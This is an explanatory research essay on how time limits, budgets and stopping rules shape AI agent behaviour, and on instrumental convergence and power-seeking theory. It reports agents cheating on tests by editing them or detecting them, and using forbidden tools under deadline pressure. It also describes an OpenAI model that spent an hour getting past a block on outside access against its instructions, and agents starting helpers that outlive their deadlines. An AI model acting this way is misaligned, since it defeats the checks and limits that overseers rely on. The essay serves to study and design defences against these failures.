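A model may also fail to check an available clock. In experiments with time limits of seconds, Ma and colleagues gave models a timer and set the limit at three-quarters of the model's usual time. GPT-5.1 used the timer in only 8% of attempts at graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it in every attempt at competition mathematics but finished only a third of the problems on time.

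The earlier results for this method showed that training can teach a model to act on the time, but further training without time in the reward can weaken this ability. After practising on worked examples that met their time limits, the model finished 47% of the mathematics problems on time. Further reinforcement learning reduced this to 33% when the reward left out time, and raised it to the 53% mentioned earlier when the reward included it.

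That reward includes a small bonus for using more of the available time. For a correct answer delivered at time *t* with a limit of *T*, the bonus is

bonus = λ · sin(π/2 · t/T)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. A model that uses half the time gets 71% of the bonus, and one that uses all of it gets 100%. The formula counts elapsed time, whatever the model does with it. A model that finds the answer early can therefore increase its reward by waiting, just as Astra satisfied its instructions by sleeping.

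### Judging when information is out of date

Time also passes between messages, so an agent has to judge whether what it looked up earlier still holds. An hour later, a share price is probably out of date, but a published regulation probably isn't. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, collected 1,864 conversations in which the user's last question could be answered from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. They made three versions of each conversation, with different delays before the last question, and asked at least five people per version which response they would prefer. They kept the 3,016 cases where people largely agreed.

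The researchers then scored 18 models on how well they matched these preferences, with random guessing getting 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%, as expected, since the models couldn't see the delay. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they could see the time, whether or not people thought a new call was necessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, perhaps treating the number of turns as a sign that information was old.

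Reasoning did not help much. The Qwen3 models referred to a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their chains of reasoning, even though every message began with one. A short reminder that time had passed also had little effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models. Training on people's choices produced much larger gains, although Cheng and colleagues could try it only on open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

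### Budgets for tool calls

Many harnesses limit the number of tool calls, which is easier to count than time. The count is a rough substitute for time, since one call may take a second and another an hour. For a research agent, however, each search also lets it find out more.

A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops before using it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard research questions, with tools for searching the web and reading pages. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 uses of each tool increased accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The agent made about 14 searches on average and then stopped, either because it had settled on an answer or because it was stuck.

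The researchers then added a note after each tool result showing how many calls the agent had used and how many remained. With a limit of 100 calls, this raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of only 10, the agent scored 12.8%, about the same as the original agent with a limit of 100, and the cost per question fell from 9.9 to 6.8 cents. The researchers also gave the agent advice on how to search at different budget levels, so the count alone may not explain the improvement.

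A more elaborate version, called BATS, checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question, marking each condition as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then accepts the answer, continues with the same approach or tries another, depending partly on the remaining budget. When the agent stopped at the first answer that passed this check, its accuracy was 18.7%. When it used the rest of its budget on new attempts and then chose among the accepted answers, accuracy rose to 24.6%. Since continuing improved accuracy, the check must have accepted some wrong answers.

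### Whether agents warn that they will not finish

An agent that can't finish within its budget should notice this before the budget runs out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded complete runs, then showed each model its own runs up to a given step. They asked it to estimate a range for how much more budget it would need to finish, or to say that the task was now impossible.

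The models were consistently too optimistic. For every combination of model and task, they underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings that a run would fail came in its last fifth. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at these estimates.

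In AgentTime, by contrast, most forecasts were too high, but the two studies measured different things. AgentTime asked models how many minutes a task would take before they started it, and a model may base its answer on how long people take. The other study mostly asked agents partway through a run how many more tokens or other resources they would need. People's working times don't help with that estimate, and an agent that doesn't expect further mistakes will leave out the resources needed to correct them.

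Even late warnings can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness had ended each run as soon as the model called the task impossible, it would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The savings were largest in the software and warehouse tasks and close to zero in the searches, which were usually over before any warning came. The calculation doesn't subtract the tokens needed to ask the model for an estimate at every step.

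Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on what a finished task is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 40 of them fail. If early stopping saves half the cost of the failed runs, or $40, but loses three successes, it is worthwhile only if each success is worth less than about $13.

Training made models better at judging whether a task could still be finished, but it helped less with estimating the resources they would still need. A 7-billion-parameter model's judgments of whether a puzzle was still solvable were correct 25.5% of the time at first and about 90% of the time after training on examples. Its ranges for the resources still needed contained the true figure only 47% of the time, even after further reinforcement learning. Training on one kind of task also carried over poorly to another.

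### When an agent keeps trying

An agent that meets an obstacle can report it or look for a way around it. Looking for a way around often makes an agent useful, but some obstacles are restrictions it's supposed to respect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it.

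In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the test instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model followed the test instructions and spent about an hour getting past a block on outside access. Earlier models had given up on that step. A rule such as "continue until every step is done" would have required the same behaviour, because it doesn't specify which steps to abandon when they can't be completed by permitted means.

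OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Monitoring single actions had not been enough, because a series of individually acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. In July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no further serious cases. It did not say how often the behaviour had occurred before, so the account shows that persistence can cause such incidents but not how common they are.

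### A way to give up

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a controlled experiment on what agents do when no honest solution exists. It altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, the specification might require a function to return 2 while the test accepts only 3. The agents were told to follow the specification, so they could pass the tests only by cheating.

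GPT-5 cheated on 54% of software repairs with contradictory tests, and on 76% of repairs in which a single test had the wrong expected result. Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to, and others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected result. On shorter programming problems with one wrong test, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. When the short problems had contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test.

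On the software repairs, a similarly strict instruction lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. The harness may have weakened the instruction's effect. The instruction asked the agent to stop if the tests were wrong, but the loop required a fixed number of turns and reported the failed tests after each attempt. Allowing several attempts instead of one also raised the average cheating rate across the models slightly, from 33% to 38%.

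Zhong and colleagues then let the agents end the run by submitting a request for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Part of the reduction occurs because an agent that has ended its run can no longer cheat. But the agents had to choose to end the run, and the OpenAI models usually did when they could.

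These models date from 2025, but the problem has not disappeared, as GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in Ozer and Nti's 2026 coding tests showed.

### Deadline pressure and misconduct

If agents are more likely to cheat when they can't finish a task properly, a deadline could increase cheating by leaving less time for the proper method. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of pressure in 979 simulated scenarios involving cybersecurity, dangerous biology and chemistry, and AI systems that copy themselves. In each scenario, the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same task, and is explicitly warned about the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can finish only by using the forbidden one.

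The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure, including a shortage of time, money or other resources. All six made models more likely to use the forbidden tool, and stronger pressure had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate of forbidden tool use under pressure, at 79.0%, and o3 had the lowest of the four models the researchers examined most closely.

The models also relied heavily on the tool's name. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name but kept its warning, o4-mini's rate of using it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, which suggests that it wasn't weighing the consequences.

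Because the safe tool never works, the overall rates measure how agents respond to the combination of pressure and an unfinishable task. The increase over the same scenarios without pressure is better evidence for the effect of pressure itself. It suggests that a deadline can encourage misconduct, at least when the permitted method is failing. It doesn't show that a deadline alone would lead an agent to break rules if it could still finish the task properly or hand over a partial result.

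### Building a stopping rule for agents

A usable stopping rule needs a test of whether the task is complete, a budget, and a permitted way to report failure, because each makes up for a weakness in the other two.

An agent shouldn't be able to change the test that decides whether its task is complete. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from the agent reduced cheating to almost zero but made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, because it could no longer learn from the tests. Making the tests read-only restored most of the performance, but the agent could still write code tailored to them. A harness could therefore show the agent some tests and keep others for a final check. For research tasks, a checklist like the one in BATS can serve as the test, though it will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

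A time budget should be a maximum, not a target. "Work for up to an hour and stop when the tests pass" gives the agent no reason to idle, whereas "work for a full hour" does. If the agent has to plan around the budget, the harness should show how much time is left, since the agent may not track or check this itself. A cutoff outside the model is still necessary in case the agent ignores the budget.

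Within the budget, the agent has to decide whether the rest of the work is worth its cost. If a partial result has no value, it should continue when

p · V > C

A simple stopping rule is to continue while *pV* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of finishing within the remaining budget, *V* is the value of the finished result and *C* is the expected cost of continuing. Suppose the result is worth $20 and the agent estimates a 50% chance of finishing at a further cost of $5. Continuing looks worthwhile because the expected value is $10. If the true chance is 20% and the true cost is $8, the agent should stop, because the expected value is only $4. Optimism raises the estimate of *p* and lowers the estimate of *C*, so a harness should correct both using the results of similar runs. The rule also leaves out the option of stopping later, which can make it worth continuing a little longer to learn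 more.

A failure report has to end the run, and it must not count as badly as a detected attempt to cheat. How much credit it should earn in training depends on how often cheating goes unnoticed. Suppose honest success earns 1, undetected cheating also earns 1, detected cheating earns 0 and a failure report earns *f*. If the developer detects cheating with probability *d*, reporting failure is better for the agent than cheating only if

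f > 1 − d

In *ImpossibleBench*, language models acting as monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems, so the reward for giving up, *f*, would have to be above 0.11–0.14. On the software repairs they detected only 42–65%, so *f* would have to be above 0.35–0.58. But with *f* at 0.58, the agent would do better to give up on any task it had less than a 58% chance of completing honestly.

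Penalising detected cheating reduces the credit required. If detected cheating earns −1 instead of 0, the condition becomes f > 1 − 2d, and a credit of just over 0.16 is enough even when the monitor catches only 42% of cases. The agent would then keep working on tasks with a much lower chance of success. It might also learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses, which would lower *d* and raise the required credit again.

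## Whether a shorter horizon weakens the incentive to gather resources

An agent whose budget is too small for its task can report that it will not finish or try to get a bigger budget. More money or computing power would help with almost any task, so some researchers expect advanced AI agents to gather as much of both as they can. An agent that cares only about the near future seems to have less reason to do this, because it has little time to use what it gathers.

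### The argument from instrumental convergence

Many researchers still use an argument put forward by Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help with the final ones. Some instrumental goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so a capable agent is likely to pursue them even if we know nothing about its final goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists survival, information and resources among the usual candidates for such instrumental goals, and treats them all as forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

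Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells an extreme example from Marvin Minsky in which an agent told to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computers, because more computation makes success more likely.

The argument depends on the agent's time horizon, because gathering resources usually means giving something up now for a benefit later. If Minsky's agent had to deliver its proof this evening and nothing after that counted, it would gain nothing from a plan to convert the planet over several years. Carlsmith (2022) adds in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a myopic agent is more likely than one with long-term goals to give up power once it has finished using it.

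### When gathering pays

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step. Alternatively, it can earn nothing for *k* steps while it gathers resources, then earn *m* at every step afterwards. If the agent discounts, working straight away is worth 1/(1 − γ) and gathering first is worth γ^k · m/(1 − γ). Gathering is better if

γ^k · m > 1

If the agent instead has a deadline after *T* steps, working straight away earns *T* and gathering first earns m(T − k). Gathering is then better if

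T > km/(m − 1)

| Steps spent gathering (k) | Reward per step afterwards (m) | Gathering pays if γ is above | Gathering pays if the deadline is later than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.989 | 150 steps |
| 10 | 3 | 0.90 | 15 steps |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 steps |
| 10 | 100 | 0.63 | 10.1 steps |

A short horizon prevents slow gathering but has little effect on fast gathering. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, an agent would take up to four steps to triple its reward, but not ten. Speed also matters if the deadline is set in hours. An agent that becomes ten times as fast at gathering can do ten hours' worth in one hour, which lowers the shortest deadline at which gathering is worthwhile from 15 hours to 1.5.

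A very large gain can make gathering resources worthwhile for an agent that discounts heavily, but not for one whose deadline comes too soon. If ten steps of gathering multiplied the reward by a million, the discount threshold would fall to 0.25, and a larger gain would lower it further. The deadline threshold would never fall below ten steps, because an agent can't use resources that arrive after its deadline.

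Discounting and deadlines also differ in how much gathering they lead to. Suppose every further ten steps of gathering triples the agent's reward per step again. With γ = 0.95, each round of gathering raises the discounted value of the agent's plan by about 80%, so it keeps gathering and never starts earning. With a deadline at 100 steps, the agent gathers for 90 steps and earns for the last ten. The deadline limits gathering, but the agent still multiplies its earning power almost 20,000 times. Real resources usually bring diminishing returns, which would stop both agents sooner.

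A closer deadline also reduces the risk worth taking to gather resources. Suppose gathering takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and then triples its reward per step, but might fail and leave it with nothing. An agent that maximizes expected reward should accept a risk of failure of up to 63% if it has 100 steps, but only up to 33% if it has 20.

### When impatience makes gathering more attractive

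In this model the agent receives reward at every step, but many tasks give reward only when they are finished. Suppose a task takes 100 steps at the agent's normal speed, and the agent can again spend ten steps gathering resources that make it three times as fast. If it gathers first, it finishes after 44 steps instead of 100.

An agent that discounts the finished result will gather here, however low its γ, because the result is worth more if it comes sooner. Steeper discounting strengthens the incentive: finishing at step 44 is worth 1.8 times as much as finishing at step 100 when γ = 0.99, and 18 times as much when γ = 0.95. A penalty for delay also favours gathering. With a deadline at step 50, the agent can finish only if it gathers. A deadline removes the incentive only if it is so tight that the agent would fail either way.

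*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's example of a badly specified goal. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person so that it can run all its trials at once. A more patient system would have less reason to prefer this plan to ordinary trials. Designers who want an agent to gather fewer resources should therefore be careful about rewarding speed, since impatience discourages gathering only when the agent must give up earlier rewards to do it.

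### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The gathering model assumes that resources are useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove that something similar holds for most goals. They considered environments with a finite number of states and agents that always follow an optimal policy. They defined the power of a state *s* as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

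POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest discounted value the agent can achieve, and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In one of their examples, every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5. A state from which it can choose between two places, and stay in either, has a power of 0.67, because the better of two random rewards averages two-thirds. Neither figure depends on γ. If the agent can stay in only one of the two places and has to leave the other after one step, the state's power is still 0.67 at γ = 0, because a myopic agent counts only the next step's reward, but it falls to 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

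Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible order. An action tends to be optimal if it does better than the alternative in at least as many of these versions as it does worse.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves some theorems for every discount factor γ. If the paths open to the agent after one action include a copy of all the paths open after another, the action with more paths tends to be optimal and to give the agent more power. The copy has to match the original step by step, which is rare in practice. Other theorems in the paper apply to many more environments because they compare only the states in which the agent can end up in the long run, but they cover only γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. One of these theorems shows that such agents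 tend to avoid shutdown.

Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that clearly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues' claim about gathering resources is only a conjecture, and it covers only agents with γ close to 1. Their strongest results therefore concern patient agents.

Even when a theorem proves that a tendency exists for every γ, its strength can depend on γ. Suppose two paths each begin with one state that has a random reward. One path then leads to a single final state, while the other lets the agent choose between two. At γ = 0 the agent ignores the final states, so it is equally likely to prefer either path. It prefers the path with the choice 52% of the time at γ = 0.1, 62% at γ = 0.5 and 67% at γ = 0.9. Discounting by half at every step removes less than a third of the effect, because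 the extra option is only two steps away.

Even a patient agent does not always benefit from gaining more power. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route gives access to three final states and another leads directly to two of them. The first route gives more power, but it is a detour for two-thirds of the possible reward functions.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems to many other ways of making decisions, so the tendency to seek power doesn't require perfect optimisation. The theorems still rely on counting possible goals, though, and designers don't choose an agent's goals at random.

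### Short-term and lasting options

Turner's thesis shows that the discount factor γ also affects which actions count as seeking power. At γ = 0, when actions have predictable results, the most powerful state is the one with the most options at the next step. At γ = 1, only lasting options count. Turner suggests that short-sighted agents might tend to gather short-term power and patient ones long-term power, but does not prove it.

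Suppose an agent can choose between two halls. The first opens onto five rooms, and the agent can spend one step in one of them before moving to an exit that all five share. The second opens onto two rooms, and the agent can stay in either one forever. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the first hall has a power of 5/6 − γ/3, and the second has a power of 2/3 at every γ. The first hall therefore gives more power when γ is below 0.5, and the second gives more when γ is above it.

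A short horizon may change which resources are worth having for an AI agent. An agent with an hour left has no use for a data centre that takes two years to build, but it could still use a rented server, a colleague's password or money already in an account. Someone monitoring a short-horizon agent should therefore pay particular attention to resources it could obtain and use quickly.

A short horizon can also make an agent pass up power. The thesis includes an example in which one of two paths leads to more power at every discount factor γ above 0. But when γ = 0.12 and rewards are drawn from one particular distribution, the other path is optimal in about 91% of draws.

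### What helps a goal and what an agent will do

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for an AI catastrophe needs, is that agents will pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the law also matter.

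A shorter horizon mainly affects whether gathering resources would help an agent achieve its goals. The agent has no instrumental reason to gather resources that can't help before the deadline. When resources could help in time, what the agent does depends on its other goals. An agent that cares enough about people's welfare would not take resources if doing so made people worse off, even with an unlimited future.

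Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about shutdown and keeping options open, not the disempowerment of humanity, and that seeking power in their sense is compatible with wanting to help people.

The proofs also rely on counting states. If a designer replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, the same reasoning would imply that most agents tend to go there. Either they would, and the danger is easy to avoid, or they would treat these states as much alike, and the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

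Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. Someone who likes helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her could not easily have ended up with those two values swapped. Training doesn't pick goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

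To show that language models understand more than the literal goal, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer is weak evidence of what a model would do, since GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct in Ozer and Nti's study did not match its answers. But cheating on a test is far less extreme than seizing control of the world's resources, so Thorstad is right that the catastrophic version of the claim needs its own argument.

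### How well power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence, without assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. To represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, he treats its preferences as randomly generated. Such an agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers every distribution the second does and more. It is almost certain to choose the first if the extra power would let it improve on every distribution available in the second, whatever its preferences.

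Real choices are rarely so easy to compare, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which of two situations such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another kind lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

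| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it makes one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Satisfied with only one | 11% | 25% |

We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its preferences, because an agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best.

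An agent's behavior is easier to predict when the agent could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent would find such power attractive unless its prospects were already very good or trying for it meant giving up a great deal. Instrumental convergence is much less useful for predicting behavior in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for such power and trying for it is risky.

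A deadline gives us some of the missing information about an agent's preferences. If nothing after this evening counts for the agent, it is indifferent between outcomes that differ only from tomorrow onwards, so power over what happens then has no value to it. Near-absolute power would therefore tempt the agent only if it could gain and use that power before the evening ends. That would be difficult for an agent competing with people and other machines, but the deadline gives less protection against an agent that could do it in minutes.

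### When running out of resources ends the run

In the gathering model, an agent can always work without extra resources. In practice, an agent may have to stop if it runs out of money, tokens or its user's patience, so even an agent with a limited horizon has a reason to build up a reserve.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards and whose run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent tries only to maximise its total reward over a fixed number of steps, with no built-in attitude to risk. It still has a reason to be cautious, because it would lose all later rewards if its run ended early, and a reason to gamble when its budget is low, because it can't lose more than it has.

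The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction. If satisfaction reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The last column of the table gives the average change when the assistant has 10 points and one reply left, so it can't lose more than 10 points.

| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average change | Average with 10 points and one reply left |
|---|---|---|---|
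| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user on average. But when the assistant has only one reply left, it gives the very detailed answer, because the user would bear most of the possible 100-point loss. When it has many replies left, it asks for more detail until it has built up more than 20 points before switching to the moderate answer.

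A closer deadline reduces the reserve an agent needs. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent can safely ignore the danger of running out once its budget covers the largest possible loss at every remaining step. If it could lose up to 20 at each step, a reserve of 200 is enough with ten steps left, and 40 is enough with two. A shorter horizon therefore weakens the incentive to stockpile, but it can make an agent with a small budget reckless.

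Rewarding the safe reply more would prevent this. A longer horizon could too, but it would restore the agent's reason to stockpile. A designer could also give the agent enough budget from the start that it doesn't need to stockpile or gamble. A larger penalty for the worst outcome would not help, because the agent already expects to escape most of the loss.

### Evidence from current models

Few experiments have tested how changing an agent's horizon affects its behaviour towards resources. Jarne Ornia and colleagues ran a small one on five language models, changing the horizon only in the prompt. A model started with $1 and chose between a coin that always paid $1 and a coin that won or lost $10 with equal probability. The game ended if the model ran out of money. The risky coin is the better first choice with three rounds to play, because the model can lose only its $1, but the safe coin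 is better with ten.

All five models chose the safe coin in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the risky coin when told to think for as long as they needed, and the safe coin when told to answer quickly. The two models without reasoning chose the safe coin in both games. The researchers describe these results as qualitative, and the models' explanations are another reason for caution. In the ten-round game, Gemini counted a loss as the full $10, although it had correctly limited the loss in the three-round game. It reached the right answer partly through this mistake, so its switch between coins doesn't show that it understood the effect of the horizon.

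Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) measured how training affects such behaviour, but didn't compare horizons. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, they tested versions of the open language model OLMo-3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards that a program could check. The rate of instrumental behaviour, which includes acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight, was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% around step 200 and fell to 11.8% by the end. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model seek more power, though testing only halfway through would have shown an increase.

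Pardo and colleagues' hopping robot shows that a horizon can shape what a trained agent does. But the robot had no resources to gather, and the researchers had built the time limit into its task. Carlsmith expects that training on tasks with many sequential steps will often produce agents with long-term goals by default, and that there will be demand for such agents. A developer who wants a short horizon would then have to check that the agent has learned one.

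The gathering model suggests a way to test whether agents learn the discount factor used in training. In a game where ten steps of gathering triple the reward for every later step, an agent that has learned to discount with γ = 0.85 should start earning immediately, while one with γ = 0.95 should gather first. If agents trained with γ = 0.85 gathered anyway, the training discount factor would not reliably indicate how far ahead they look.

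## When a time limit fails to restrain an agent and what makes it hold

A deadline removes an agent's reason to gather resources that would arrive too late to help. It doesn't stop the agent from using everything within reach before the deadline, or from leaving behind damage and programs that are still running. Training may also fail to give the agent the short time horizon its developers intended.

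### Doubt about whether the task is done

Suppose an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it could stop, or it could count them again in case it made a mistake. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains his argument that such an agent would always value becoming more certain over doing nothing. An agent with a modest-sounding goal could therefore turn most of the available resources into infrastructure for checking its work.

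To see how time limits affect repeated checking, suppose the finished task is worth 1, the agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance it has failed, and each check halves that chance by finding and correcting half of the remaining errors.

| Check | Doubt afterwards | Gain from the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| Third | 0.125% | 0.00125 |
| Fourth | 0.0625% | 0.000625 |

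Every check adds some value, so an agent with a deadline but no penalty for delay keeps checking until time runs out. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops after three. It also stops after three if it applies a discount factor of 0.999 per check and has to finish checking before it delivers.

However, the penalty for taking time has to continue after delivery. Otherwise, an agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible might bring it quickly and then check forever that it had arrived. If the milk has arrived, checking adds no penalty, and if it hasn't, the agent can still fetch some. A fixed ten-minute deadline prevents this, because after ten minutes nothing the agent does can change whether the milk arrived in time.

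A penalty per minute also differs from a penalty per check because the agent can reduce it by checking faster. At one check a minute, the agent in the table gains 0.00875 from three checks and loses 0.003 to the penalty, for a net gain of about 0.006. With enough computers to make ten checks a minute, it would gain almost 0.01 and lose only 0.001. So it would have a reason to get more computers, unless the designer also penalized the computation they use.

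### Goals that are satisfied with enough

Another proposal is to make satisficing part of the goal, so that the goal counts as met once the agent's probability of success reaches, say, 99.5%. In the example above, a single check would be enough.

Bostrom objects that extravagant plans also meet such a standard. Checking the paperclips once and building a data centre to check them a billion times would both give at least a 99.5% chance of success, so the goal gives the agent no reason to prefer the first plan. Its choice may depend on which plan it thinks of first. The designer could tell it to choose the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources, but that works only if the measure includes other people's resources. Otherwise, a plan that runs on hijacked computers would appear to use very little.

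A modest goal with a deadline can still help restrain an agent. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one that wants between three and five before 5 p.m. today. The second can get over 99% of the value available to it without doing anything destructive, so it would gain little by acting destructively.

Whether that small gain is worth pursuing depends on the risk. Suppose seizing more computers would raise the agent's chance of success from 99% to 99.99% if nobody interfered, but carried a 2% risk that people would stop it before it made any paperclips. Its overall chance would fall to about 98%, so it should leave the computers alone. If the agent were so capable that the risk was only 0.1%, its chance would rise to 99.89% and it should seize them. Carlsmith likewise expects modest goals to be safest in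 agents that are not arbitrarily powerful.

### Harm that comes after the deadline

An agent that counts nothing after a deadline has no reason to avoid harm that comes later. Suppose one plan scores 100 and does no damage, while another scores 101 and causes damage of 1,000 the day after the deadline. The agent chooses the second plan. It will accept any amount of later harm for the slightest gain before the deadline, even though it isn't trying to cause harm. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests by 5 p.m. might use a shortcut that corrupts the customer's data a month later.

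Discounting gives some protection if the harm comes soon enough. With γ = 0.9, damage of 1,000 that occurs 50 steps later counts as about 5, which outweighs the extra reward of 1. At 100 steps it counts as 0.03, so the agent accepts the damage.

Shortening an agent's horizon can make it more dangerous at first. An agent whose horizon shrinks from decades to weeks ignores more of the harm it causes but still has weeks to cause it. A short enough horizon leaves the agent no time to do much damage, but how short it must be depends on the agent's abilities. An agent that can do serious damage in an hour is not safe with a one-hour horizon.

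The best remedy is for someone with a longer horizon to estimate the later harm and deduct it from the agent's reward immediately. The estimate can be rough. In the example, an overseer who puts the chance of the damage above 0.1% would deduct more than 1, which is enough to make the harmless plan better. But an overseer who doesn't foresee the damage will deduct nothing.

### Helpers without a deadline

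Agents often start other programs or agents to help them. Suppose an agent with one hour left starts a helper and tells it to collect as much data as possible. The agent needs the helper to deliver something within the hour, but its objective doesn't cover what the helper does afterwards. If adding a deadline to the helper's instructions takes even a few seconds, a penalty for delay gives the agent a reason to leave the deadline out.

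The agent would avoid a helper that spent the whole hour gathering resources for next year, because that helper would deliver nothing in time. But if a helper delivered the data, the agent would be indifferent to whether it then stopped or continued indefinitely. The same applies to a successor the agent builds, even if the agent has no reason to change its own discount rate.

The limit therefore has to apply to everything the agent starts. The harness can give each helper only the time its parent agent has left, count its spending against the same budget, and end it when the run ends. Access to outside services should expire at the same time. These measures fail if the agent can start a program on a machine the harness doesn't control, so they depend on restricting where the agent can run code.

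### Copies that help each other

People who use an agent with a one-day horizon often start a new copy the next day. If the agent trades shares, each copy could earn more if the previous one had prepared good trades for it. A series of short-sighted agents could then behave like one agent with a long horizon, but only if each copy did work that benefits only the next.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice.

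| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current turn, but it reduces the next turn's reward by 1. An agent with discount factor γ should therefore cooperate only if γ is above 0.5, so a myopic agent (γ = 0) should always defect. But always defecting yields −0.5 per turn, compared with 0 for always cooperating.

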